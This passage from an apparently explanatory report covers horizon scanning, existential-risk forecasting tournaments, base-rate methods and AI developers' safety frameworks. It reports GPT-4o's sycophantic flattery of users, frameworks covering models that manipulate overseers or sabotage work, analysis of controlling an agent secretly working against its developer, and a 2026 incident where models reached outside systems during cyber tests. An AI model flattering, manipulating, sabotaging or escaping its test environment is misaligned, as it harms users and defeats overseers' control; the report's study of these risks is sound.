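That may be the right result for a document used to plan emergency services' preparations. The more useful decision is whether to restrict the research, and a government has to make it before anyone can build a mirror cell. Some scientists have called urgently for action, while others oppose limits because of the possible benefits. A scanning team can bring this dispute to ministers years before it could reach them through the register, but only if the team has access to them.

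Scanning has changed policy where scanners work closely with people who can act on what they find. Since 2006, the Australian government has used an online system that collects news, research and social media posts about animal and plant diseases for registered experts to sift. The system found a report of a herpes virus at a British oyster farm that had bought used equipment from an infected farm in France. Further searching showed that other ruined farms were selling their equipment abroad, and Australia began to decontaminate all used aquaculture equipment on arrival. Officials could act without a worst-case scenario or a likelihood score because the remedy was cheap and one agency could impose it.

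The conservation panel works outside government, and its influence is harder to trace. In 2014 its members reported that American food-safety regulators had learned, partly from the 2012 scan, that clearing wildlife and vegetation from around crops ("sterile farming") could damage ecosystems. They based this claim partly on a personal communication.

### Scanning with language models

Scanners spend much of their time reading, and software can already save some of it. Schmidt, Sharma and colleagues (*Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval and artificial intelligence*, 2025) tested a tool called AIDOC at a centre in Newcastle, UK, that scans for new medical technologies. An analyst marks a few relevant documents. The software represents each text as a list of numbers that captures its meaning, then moves the documents most similar to the marked ones to the top.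 The analyst labels those, and the software sorts the rest again.

The researchers replayed twelve completed scans to see how much reading the tool would have saved. One scan had 1,727 entries from clinical trial registers, of which 143 were relevant. To find 95% of the relevant entries, an analyst using the basic tool would have had to read about 39% of the total. Adding yes-or-no predictions from a language model reduced this to about 19%, or roughly 330 entries. But for a scan of news about quantum technologies, the basic tool did no better than reading in random order.

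Schmidt and colleagues report that the tool reduced screening work by around 65% at best. That figure assumes the analyst stops after finding 95% of the relevant documents, but nobody can know they have reached that point without reading everything. With a statistical rule for deciding when to stop, the reduction was about 20%. The basic tool also tends to select documents similar to those the analyst has already chosen, so it is better at speeding up a scan of a known subject than at finding a new kind of danger.

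In *BackTrend*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could identify weak signals themselves. For 25 subjects in AI research that were well established by 2024, they looked for narrower lines of work that had been obscure between 2019 and 2023 and then grew. Two researchers checked the candidates and accepted 66. Seven AI systems then had to name such early signals for each subject, using only evidence from before 2024.

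The best system, DeepSeek-R1, found 18.5% of the signals with its ten most confident answers. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its answers that were right with the share of the right answers it found, was 10.1%. F1 scores were bound to be low because the systems had to give at least ten answers to each question, and there were only about two right ones on average. Even a system that found both would have scored about 33%.

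Two annotators also reviewed 100 of the answers marked wrong. One judged 57% of them to be plausible weak signals, and the other 49%. Some may have been real signals that the researchers' method had missed. Because so many of these answers sound reasonable, a reader would also have trouble telling them from the recorded signals.

Other features of the test made it easier than real scanning. The systems had information about which subjects had become important, and some may have used later texts about how those subjects developed, despite instructions to ignore anything after 2023. More searching did not always help. One system found 6.6% of the signals with no searches, 18.2% with up to eight rounds of searching, and 10.4% with no limit. The tested models included GPT-5.4, and newer ones may do better.

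Participants in the conservation scan also used generative AI to prepare two of the issues submitted for 2026, the organisers discovered. The panel examined both more closely than the rest, and neither reached the final fifteen. Two submissions are too few to draw conclusions from, since a panel choosing 15 of the 88 scored issues at random would leave out both about 69% of the time.

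## Forecasting tournaments and estimates for events without precedent

A horizon scan lists possible dangers, but planners need a probability for each one before they can place it on a risk matrix. They can get these probabilities from a forecasting tournament, in which many people answer the same questions and the organisers score their forecasts once the outcomes are known. Tournaments work well for questions that resolve within a year or two. Organisers have also used them to estimate the chance of human extinction, but those forecasts are much harder to check.

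### Turning a worry into a scored question

Organisers first turn a worry into a question with one checkable answer. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues describe a "clairvoyance test" for such questions: somebody who could see the future should be able to answer without asking what the question means. "Will there be a nuclear war?" fails the test, because a single bomb set off by terrorists might or might not count. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*, the organisers of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) avoided the term "nuclear war" for this reason, and asked how likely it was that the use of a nuclear weapon in a single event would kill more than 1,000 people by the end of 2030.

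The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who gives 80% to an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the event does not happen, the score is 0.8² = 0.64. Organisers average the scores over many questions, and lower is better. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

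Forecasters get the best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who believes an event has a 10% chance can expect 0.09 by reporting 10%, 0.10 by reporting 0%, and 0.13 by reporting 30%.

Tournament scores are much less useful for very rare events. Suppose an event has a 1% chance, and one forecaster says 1% while another says 0.1%. Their expected Brier scores are 0.00990 and 0.00998. It would take about 2,000 such independent questions to tell the forecasters apart with reasonable confidence, and the British register has 95 entries. So a tournament can show that someone is good at judging 10% risks, but it does little to distinguish a good estimate of a rare catastrophe from one that is ten times too low.

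### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Of these, 89 were superforecasters, people who had done exceptionally well on short-range questions in earlier tournaments. The other 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general.

The participants worked through four stages. They first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. Later they joined teams, debated, and wrote a shared page with the strongest arguments for the team's median forecast and for higher and lower figures. They could revise their own forecasts until the end of October.

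The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts made in 2022, so they used "reciprocal scoring" for questions beyond 2030. Participants predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who came closest scored best. The organisers also paid bonuses for persuasive arguments. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute's staff, reports some evidence that people who do well at reciprocal scoring also make accurate short-range forecasts, but no evidence yet that this holds for long-range ones.

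The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as one that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. The table gives the median probabilities by 2100. The experts in each row are specialists in that subject, except in the last row, which covers all the specialists.

| Cause | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
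|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

The pathogen figures are the weakest. Williams explains in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the organisers feared a written discussion might give somebody dangerous ideas, so they put these questions in separate surveys that didn't ask for reasons. Only seven biorisk experts answered the final survey.

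The experts were also an unusual group. The organisers recruited some of them through bodies that work on existential risk. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which gives such risks high priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Eight of the fourteen biorisk experts were graduate students. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

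Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that superforecasters and experts did not materially change each other's minds in four months of argument. Disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive explains only part of the gap between their forecasts. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from about 0.2% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. The remaining disagreement was mostly about whether such a system could or would kill everybody. Sceptics pointed to the difficulty of reaching people in very remote places, while others argued that an AI system might need to succeed only once.

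The estimates may also partly reflect forecasters' temperament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants who gave higher odds for AI also tended to give higher odds for pathogens and nuclear weapons, although the three dangers have little in common. Question format also affected estimates in the Institute's public survey about extinction, where people who answered in odds ("1 in so many") gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. One of the Institute's staff thought the effect was probably smaller for experts and superforecasters, but nobody had measured it in those groups.

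These estimates would have had a modest effect on a British register in 2022. The superforecasters gave AI a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe by the end of 2030, and the AI experts gave it 0.35%. Over five years, that is about 0.006% and 0.2%. The lower figure is just above the old screening threshold of 0.005%, and the higher one is at the boundary between likelihood scores of 1 and 2. Both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, although the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as one from AI.

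### How the near-term forecasts turned out

The organisers included short-range questions partly to learn whose long-range forecasts to trust more. By mid-2025 they could score 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the results.

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what actually happened.

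| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the Olympiad is scored as a yes-or-no question, a forecast of 2.3% gets a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1. The experts' forecast of 8.6% gets 0.84, which is not much better.

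Participants underestimated progress in some technologies and overestimated it in others. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did.

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat the simple methods of assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat extending the trend. The simple methods did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. So, as with horizon scans, a good average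 score is poor evidence of an ability to spot new dangers.

The organisers found almost no correlation between short-range accuracy and beliefs about long-range risk, so the results do not show which group's odds of catastrophe to believe. The AI experts did better on AI progress, but this is weak evidence for trusting their odds more, because four questions about the same fast trend are closer to one observation than to four. Somebody can also be right about how capable AI systems will become and wrong about whether they will kill people.

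### Estimating the chance of something that has never happened

Forecasters usually start from a base rate, how often similar events have happened before. For a nuclear catastrophe, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the most common base rate among XPT teams was zero, because Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than 10% of humanity. Other participants counted the two bombings as one or two hostile uses of nuclear weapons in 77 years. One team noted that such choices could change the final estimate tenfold or more. Participants who started from zero also disagreed on how to turn that into a probability.

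The standard method is Laplace's rule of succession. Under this rule, if something has happened *n* times in a row, the chance that it happens again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) (Zabell, 1989, *The Rule of Succession*). Here, *n* is the number of consecutive years without the event, and the formula gives the chance of another such year. The rule assumes that the event has the same unknown chance every year, and that before looking at the record, every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally plausible.

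To find the chance that the next *m* years are all quiet, multiply the yearly chances, adding one more quiet year to the record each time:

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) × (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3) × … × (*n* + *m*)/(*n* + *m* + 1) = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

Under Laplace's rule of succession, the chance of at least one event in the next *m* years, after *n* years without one, is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). After 80 years without an event, the chance over the next ten is 10/91, or about 11%.

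The answer depends heavily on when the count begins. These are the results in 2026 for the use of a nuclear weapon in war:

| Count quiet years from | Quiet years | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1945, the bombing of Nagasaki | 81 | 11% |
| 1949, the first Soviet bomb | 77 | 11% |
| 1991, the end of the Soviet Union | 35 | 22% |
| 2022, Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine | 4 | 67% |

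*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* recommends starting the count when the event became significantly more likely than before. For nuclear war, for example, years before two countries had nuclear weapons should not count, because no such war was possible. This rules out starting in 1900 but helps little in choosing between 1949 and 2022. XPT teams split over whether the war in Ukraine had begun an unusually dangerous period, and somebody who thinks it did could defend the last row.

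The unit of time also affects the estimate. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) imagine a region that has gone ten years without an earthquake. Laplace's rule puts the chance of an earthquake in the next decade at 1/3 if the record is counted as one quiet decade, but at 10/21, or 48%, if it is counted as ten quiet years. Their corrected formula, *m*/(*n* + *m*), where *n* is the length of the quiet record and *m* is the length of the forecast period, gives the same answer in any unit, which here is 50%. For 80 quiet years it gives 11.1%, almost the same as before, so the correction matters mainly when the record is short.

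A new technology has a very short record. Before any years have been observed, Laplace's rule gives a 10/11, or 91%, chance of disaster within ten years, whether the technology is a weapon or a kitchen appliance. That figure comes almost entirely from the rule's starting assumption that a yearly chance of 90% is as plausible as one of 1%. Sevilla and Erdil warn that both versions of the rule perform particularly badly when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait.

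The rule also doesn't account for an event's size. Applied in 2022 to the eight years up to the end of 2030, it gives a 9.3% chance both of a nuclear weapon killing more than 1,000 people and of a nuclear catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity, because neither had happened since 1945. The superforecasters gave 4% for the first and 0.5% for the second, because they could consider how many weapons the larger event would require.

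A register that relied on Laplace's rule would be close to useless for emerging risks. A hazard would need about 100,000 years without a disaster to fall below the old British minimum of 1 in 20,000 over five years. Any technology that had gone ten years without a disaster would have a 31% chance of one in the next five, enough for the top likelihood score. Officials therefore have to estimate emerging risks from how the harm would happen, which is much harder to check than a count of years.

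### Questions that nobody asks

The most important limit of tournaments for a register is that they score only the questions somebody thought to write. If British officials had run a tournament in 2018 on their register's two entries for infectious disease, superforecasters could have forecast both very well without anyone raising the possibility of a coronavirus pandemic.

Asking forecasters for the total risk as well as the risk from each cause is a partial check for missing causes. The superforecasters' medians for extinction by 2100 from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural disasters add up to about 0.47%, but their median for extinction from any cause was 1%. At face value, about half the risk comes from causes the organisers did not ask about. However, medians don't have to add up, and people are careless with very small numbers. The remainder is far below Ord's estimate of 1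 in 30 for unforeseen risks of human origin, though his definition of catastrophe is broader.

Williams found a similar gap in the biorisk results. The experts estimated a much higher overall risk from engineered pathogens than the superforecasters did, but the two groups gave fairly similar answers about laboratory leaks and biological weapons. The experts may have been considering a route that no question covered, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen on purpose.

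Before the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risks, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term proxies are hard to find. They wanted organisers to improve their questions as well as their forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI to search systematically for questions, resolving by 2030, whose answers would change their minds the most on average. The worried group, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. For example, a worried participant might give an event a 10% chance, and might raise their estimate of catastrophe from 20% to 50% if it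 happened and lower it to about 17% if it did not. The expected change is 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 3.3, or about 6 percentage points. The expected change is zero for an event that is certain to happen, even an alarming one.

This is a good way to choose between questions, and officials could use it to decide which early signs of a listed risk to watch for. It is less useful for finding new risks, because participants begin with a danger they all know about.

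ForecastBench, the Institute's test for AI forecasters, generates questions on a much larger scale. Software fills in templates with data on armed conflict, the economy, share prices and Wikipedia, and the organisers add questions from prediction markets. The templates can only produce questions about things somebody already measures, and a new kind of danger usually has no data series yet. Expert panels like the one in the conservation scan are a better source of candidate risks, and forecasters could then put probabilities on them.

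### Accuracy over decades

There is little evidence on how well anybody forecasts ten or more years ahead. Luke Muehlhauser reviewed old forecasting exercises in *How feasible is long-range forecasting?*, published by the funder Coefficient Giving, and concluded that it was difficult to learn much from them. Many forecasts were too vague to judge, and few came with a probability. The review does quote some that can be checked, such as a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000. The actual number was about 6.1 billion.

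The study by Tetlock and colleagues is one of the few with both probability forecasts and known outcomes. In 1988 and 1997 they asked specialists and generalists how likely various countries were to become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also asked about changes to national borders. By 2022 they could score all the answers. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy fell faster over time on borders, where expertise had given no advantage at short range.

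So some foresight over 25 years is possible, at least on slow-moving subjects. The researchers chose outcomes that change rarely and have known causes, to give the forecasters "a sporting chance". They also admit to small samples, a flawed probability scale and a rushed schedule. The specialists could learn from countries that had acquired nuclear weapons before 1988. Someone estimating the risk from a technology that does not exist yet has no such cases, and the study provides no evidence that expertise would help as much there.

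### AI forecasters in 2026

AI systems are now about as good as the best human forecasters on short-range questions. The forecasting website Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. The latest gap is not statistically significant, since luck alone would produce one at least that large about 93% of the time if the teams were equally good. Individually, four professionals still finished above every bot.

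Bots also did well in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. In August, de Neufville (2026) noted in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a bot was leading the summer contest and that bots held five of the top ten places. AI systems finished first and second. De Neufville, a forecaster, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

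The results on ForecastBench are similar. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The comparison relies on extrapolation, because the Institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. A critical analysis, *The copier line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench demonstrably beat the market prices they had been shown. A program that copied the price would have been hard to beat on those questions, so the scores are weak evidence of how the systems would judge an event that has no market.

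AI makes forecasts cheaper for governments. Hiring a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Officials could now ask several AI systems for the probability of every candidate risk on the reserve list, and ask again each month to see which probabilities were rising.

Relying on those systems to decide what to do about a danger would be riskier. A minister considering a stockpile wants a conditional forecast of how much buying it would reduce expected deaths. About a year ago, the Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Its researchers are now studying the problem with Freeciv, a strategy game, because they can replay a saved game with one decision changed and see what difference it makes. Nobody has shown that AI systems can forecast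 decades ahead either.

Forecasts of AI progress, by both people and machines, have been too low year after year. In summer 2026, top forecasters put the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, within the year at 5%. OpenAI published a solution to one in September. Some researchers regard the underestimates since 2022 as a single piece of bad luck, because AI abilities tend to rise together. Others suspect the forecasting method is at fault. Good forecasters usually start from the historical rate and adjust it slightly, which works for elections and wars but may fail for a technology whose rate of change is increasing. If that is right, the forecasters with the best records will be least reliable on the kind of risk that is already hardest to score in a register.

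## How AI developers choose which dangers to track

The companies that build the most advanced AI systems also have little history to go on, but they usually start by testing what a model can do rather than by estimating likelihood. Each publishes a frontier safety framework, a policy that names the dangerous capabilities it tracks and the stronger precautions it promises to take when a model reaches a set level. These frameworks work like short risk registers with their own rules for which risks to include, and the company itself proposes, screens and scores the risks.

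### OpenAI's five tests

The maker of ChatGPT has the most explicit admission rules. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff track a capability only if the risk it creates passes all five of these tests:

1. Plausible: staff can describe a chain of causes leading from the capability to a severe harm.
2. Measurable: staff can find or build evaluations that closely follow the potential for that harm.
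3. Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. Net new: nobody could cause the harm at that scale, at that cost or with those skills using the tools of about 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

Three capabilities meet OpenAI's criteria: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyber attacks, and speeding up AI research itself. Each has two thresholds. At "High", a model makes an existing danger much worse, for example by helping a novice make a known pathogen, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before release. At "Critical", a model creates an unprecedented danger, for example by helping an expert design a new pathogen, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development.

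Five more capabilities are on a list for further research, which resembles the reserve list for Britain's register. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons there because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. A nuclear explosion would be severe enough to qualify, so the danger appears to have been moved because it is too hard to measure. British officials applied a similar rule when they held back risks for lack of evidence.

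Requiring a danger to pass all five tests makes omissions more likely. If staff judge each test correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, they will include a danger that meets all five only 59% of the time (0.9^5).

OpenAI still used these rules in September 2026, when Astra became the first model it rated Critical for cyber attacks, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. But the company had already announced a revision in August, writing in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework.

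### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets no minimum number of deaths. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, covers "catastrophic" risks, meaning the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence. It has four thresholds:

- helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons
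- replacing the scarce experts needed to make new ones
- being trusted with sensitive work while having enough independence and guile to sabotage it
- automating, or dramatically speeding up, research in fields such as AI, energy and weapons

Anthropic counts the research threshold as met if it observes "or expects" AI progress at double its earlier pace, with automation a plausible cause. This looks further ahead than the old British rule for attacks, which excluded a threat until somebody was capable of carrying it out. But Anthropic evaluates only AI research for now, partly because it is easier to assess than research in other fields. Ease of assessment therefore influences what the company tracks, even though it is not a formal test.

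Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for cyber attacks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called this odd in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He understood the argument that a cyber attack alone is not catastrophic enough, but thought the company had to deal with the danger in practice. Anthropic's proposal for legislation listed offensive cyber operations among the four risks that the law should prioritise. It is hard to see why the company would ask the law to prioritise a risk for which its own policy has no threshold.

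Anthropic's policy requires the company to explain, in a risk report every three to six months, how it decided which catastrophic risks to assess. Outsiders can then criticise the choice, but they can't predict it as easily as they can with OpenAI's tests.

Researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, look for ways a model could cause severe harm, then work out the minimum capability a model would need to play a part. The third version of its framework, from September 2025, covers weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research, and has a more exploratory section on models that might undermine human control.

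### What the EU Code requires

The European Union published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary but gives companies a way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

Companies that sign must assess four risks for their most capable models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model; and harmful manipulation. They cannot exclude any of these risks, even if it does not meet their own criteria.

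They must also look for other risks. They list what could go wrong under five headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include harm to public mental health, damage to the environment and concentration of power. They then consider factors such as how fast each harm would spread and how hard it would be to reverse, decide which risks count as "systemic", and finally write scenarios for those risks.

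METR (2025), a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, wrote a sample framework based mainly on the Code. It includes the four risks that the Code names and a step for identifying others. That step is better than the British procedure because somebody has to search for risks even when no department has proposed one. But the company decides which risks the search identifies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet European and Californian law, lists only the same four risks as the Code.

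### Manipulation under each set of rules

AI systems could manipulate people by persuading them to act against their interests, deceiving them, or running large influence campaigns. AI developers differ on whether to track this danger.

| Policy | Treatment of manipulation | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Tracked as "persuasion", one of four categories | OpenAI's choice, before it had the five tests |
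| OpenAI, April 2025 | No longer tracked | Definition of severe harm |
| EU Code, July 2025 | Companies must assess it | Named in the Code |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Added, with a threshold | A path to severe harm |
| OpenAI, May 2026, for legal compliance | Listed, without a threshold | Named in the Code |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No threshold | Not among the catastrophic risks it prioritises |

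OpenAI said it stopped tracking persuasion because the risks did not meet its definition of severe harm and many of them needed solutions from society as a whole. It kept other measures, such as a ban on using its products to manipulate political views.

Persuasion passes some of the five tests more easily than others. A model could plausibly help swing an election or start a riot. Persuasion can also be measured. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with one of 19 language models, and measured how far their opinions moved. But a change of opinion in a survey does not closely track deaths or economic losses, so the study did not measure what OpenAI's test requires. Propaganda is old, but a model that could tirelessly persuade each voter individually would be new.

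The severity test requires thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An election won by deception might cause neither, or it might lead to a war years later that causes both, but nobody could confidently trace the deaths to the chatbot. Persuasion would probably have failed the fifth test anyway, because much of the harm builds up gradually and people can rebut a false claim.

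Google DeepMind also requires severe harm, but it decided to track persuasion. Its threshold is a model that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and that could reasonably result in additional expected harm on a severe scale. Counting *expected* harm lets many small or uncertain effects add up, and the harm need not be sudden. Two companies could therefore agree on all the facts about persuasion and still disagree about whether to track it.

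In 2026, OpenAI put manipulation back on a list of risks because the EU Code names it, but did not write capability tiers for it as it did for the other three. It called its approach "exploratory" and argued that monitoring after release deals with influence operations better than testing models beforehand. That is reasonable for organised campaigns, which leave traces across many accounts, but monitoring is less useful against a model that gradually misleads individual users without their noticing.

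Anthropic's policy treats manipulation as one way a misaligned model, one whose goals conflict with its developer's, might get around its overseers. Anthropic wants evidence that its models aren't inclined to manipulate users, but mainly to help show that they won't carry out sabotage.

OpenAI's April 2025 change removed a barrier to releasing more persuasive models. The company had rated its GPT-4o model "medium" for persuasion in 2024 and, according to Fortune (2025), had previously promised not to release any model above medium risk. Experts disagreed about the new version of the framework as a whole, and some praised its clearer categories.

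### Harms that the tests exclude by design

Ten days after OpenAI published the new framework, it updated GPT-4o, and the model began to flatter users and agree with whatever they wrote. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days later. Its review, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), reported that some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off, but that standard evaluations and a trial with users had looked good. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy, the researchers' term for this habit. OpenAI then promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch.

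An episode like this would have fallen outside the Preparedness Framework even if it had lasted a year. The way the rules count damage excludes diffuse harm, even when the total is enormous. If an assistant with a billion users gave medical advice that led one user in 200,000 each year to put off needed treatment and die, the 5,000 deaths a year would meet OpenAI's severity test. But the deaths would not come all at once, and the company could correct the model when it noticed, so the danger would fail the fifth test. The 2026 compliance framework has a much lower minimum, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, but OpenAI applies it to a single incident, so none of the 5,000 deaths would count.

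The same rules exclude a gradual loss of skills among people who rely on AI, growing emotional dependence on chatbots, and the slow spread of false information. Unemployment is a partial exception because losses from it could easily exceed hundreds of billions of dollars, but they would build up over years, and governments have remedies. British officials would call these chronic risks, and the register leaves them out for a similar reason.

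There is a good argument for excluding slow harms. Companies use these frameworks to decide whether to release a model or keep training it, and holding back a model makes most sense when a mistake would be impossible to undo. A company can fix a flattering chatbot in a week, but it can't recall a pathogen. The argument's weakness is that it assumes somebody will notice slow harms in time to fix them. The risks on Britain's chronic risk list at least have owners, whereas the companies' frameworks don't specify who should measure the harms they leave out.

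### Ways to look for unlisted dangers

One of the five key elements of OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, was a continuing search for "unknown-unknowns", categories of catastrophic risk that nobody had yet identified. The 2025 version has no separate element for this and relies on a general assessment that uses internal research and advice from outside experts. Several established methods could make such a search more systematic, but most start from a harm somebody has already named.

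**Open-ended testing** lets outsiders look for trouble in a finished model without a fixed list. More than 100 outside testers examined GPT-4o before its voice feature came out, and the model occasionally continued a conversation in an imitation of the tester's own voice. A checklist written in advance would probably not have included that. But testers find only what shows up in hours or weeks of conversation, and there is no reliable count of what they miss. The sycophancy episode also suggests that developers discount testers' vague worries when the measured results are good.

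System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson at MIT, looks for hazards in how people and machines control each other. Analysts start with the losses they want to avoid, then draw a diagram of who controls what and with what feedback. For each control action, they ask whether harm could follow if it is missing, comes at the wrong time, or lasts too long, and then look for what could cause these problems.

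For a chatbot, one control action is the reward that training gives to an answer. If the feedback comes from users' ratings, an analyst would ask what happens when users like an answer that is bad for them. OpenAI found that its sycophantic update had used such ratings as an additional reward, and that these ratings had weakened the signal that limited flattery. An analysis done in advance might have found this, though the problem is easier to see in hindsight.

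Leveson reports that a team using STPA on the American missile defence system found so many ways an interceptor could launch by accident that officials delayed deployment. The evidence on AI is thinner. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), Simon Mylius applied the method to a published plan for controlling an AI agent that might secretly work against its developer. He found possible causes of failure that a less structured analysis may miss. He did this only on paper, so nobody knows how many of those causes matter in practice.

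A fault tree shows which combinations of failures could lead to one chosen disaster. Suppose someone trying to misuse a model succeeds only if its refusal training, a filter and human monitoring all fail, and each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in 1,000. If there is also a 2% chance that a single cause disables all of them, the total becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1%, which is about 21 times as high. So a fault tree is most useful for showing where safeguards share a weakness, but it can't reveal a disaster that nobody has thought to analyze.

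Probabilistic risk assessment combines such trees to estimate the risk of a whole system. Nuclear engineers made it famous with the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which concluded that small leaks and operator errors contributed more to the risk of a meltdown than the large pipe breaks regulators worried about. The Three Mile Island accident four years later involved a small leak and operator errors. By then, reviewers had criticised the study for greatly understating its uncertainty, so it was better at identifying a neglected danger than at quantifying it.

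*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues, extends the method to AI. Assessors trace paths to harms in society from a system's capabilities, its knowledge and the things it can act on, and they also work backwards from the harms. Starting from the system as well as the harms gives them a chance of finding new dangers. There is still little evidence on whether the resulting probabilities are accurate.

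Incident and near-miss reports record what has already gone wrong. NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation is a strong model. It has collected reports from pilots and controllers since 1976 and gives them some protection from penalties. The AI Incident Database, by contrast, relies largely on news stories, so it covers public failures much better than those inside companies.

In summer 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model got into outside systems during internal cyber tests, an event the company calls the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had accessed real organisations during evaluations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI had already warned in its 2025 framework that a model able to escape its test environment could undermine the company's control of every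 other risk, but it had not applied its monitoring to every training run and test in which models used tools. After the incident it paused some training for two weeks, isolated its test environments more strictly and extended the monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

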